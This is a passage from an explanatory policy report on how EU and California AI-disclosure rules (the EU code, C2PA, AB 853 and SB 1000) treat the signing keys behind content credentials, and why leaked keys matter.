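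IPTC (2026) interprets the code's rule on signed metadata as one that only C2PA's standard can meet. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (July 2026) lists the standard's current version as 2.4, which apparently still makes checking for revocation optional. A company could therefore follow the code in full, lose its key and revoke the certificate, and other companies' validators could still accept forgeries.

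California has no equivalent of the EU's sentence on keys. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines a digital signature but doesn't regulate the key that makes it. From January 2027, the bill requires large platforms to show users whether a file has provenance data and whether any digital signatures are "available". It doesn't expressly require platforms to verify the signature or check for revocation, though a court might read that duty into its reference to data that "reliably indicates" where content came from. Camera makers' duties start in January 2028, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation per day.

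*New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (Morgan Lewis, August 2026) listed the main changes in a further bill, SB 1000, and none concerned keys. Another bill, AB 2713, would have reworked the platforms' duties. SB 1000 became law on 30 September and removed the threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A small open-source image generator could now fall under the act. From January, sites that host models will not be allowed to knowingly offer generators that don't add the required disclosures.

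SB 1000 also turned the free detection tool that providers must offer into a "disclosure verification tool", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Every provider therefore has its own validator and can turn on the revocation check there without waiting for anyone else.

The chairs of the working group that wrote the EU's marking rules describe them as aligned with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The law took effect on August 2, not August 1. The two sets of rules are aligned on marking, but only the EU's call for companies to keep their signing keys secret.

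AI labs' security commitments focus on preventing the theft of model weights. In Seoul, companies promised to protect unreleased weights and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and pictures, but promised nothing about signing keys. Their most specific public commitment on keys seems to be the EU code. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's rules for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The commitment covers only keys that sign content labels, so it would not have applied to the keys OpenAI had to replace this year, which signed apps.

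### The objection that forgers don't need keys

Someone who wants to spread a fake video can post it without credentials. C2PA's standard only records what cooperating tools put in, and it isn't designed to detect deepfakes, as the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out. The incidents also support the objection, since none of them involved a stolen key for Content Credentials. A vendor that spent its whole security budget on its labels would be defending against a theft that nobody has reported.

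The objection that signatures often go unchecked is weaker for apps, where the operating system checks them, and DigiCert's attackers went to a lot of trouble to get valid signatures for their malware. For Python packages and model weights, users have to check signatures themselves, and many don't.

A thief with a stolen signing key can do more with pictures than someone who can only make unsigned fakes. With an image generator's key, the thief can make a real photograph pass as AI output, and the NSA and its partners already worry that people exploit general distrust to discredit genuine content. A newspaper's key lets the thief impersonate a source that always signs its pictures. The agencies argue that consistently signing media makes it harder for others to pass off a fake as the signer's, but that protection disappears if the key leaks.

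The agencies also write that missing credentials should not automatically make a picture less trustworthy, because people leave them out for privacy and other good reasons. But they expect that widespread use of credentials may make the public suspicious of unsigned media anyway, which would hurt honest people who can't or won't sign and make a stolen key more valuable. California's platform rules start in January and its camera rules a year later, so an image generator's key will probably be worth more to a thief in 2028 than it is now. Storing it properly costs so little that a vendor has no good reason to wait.
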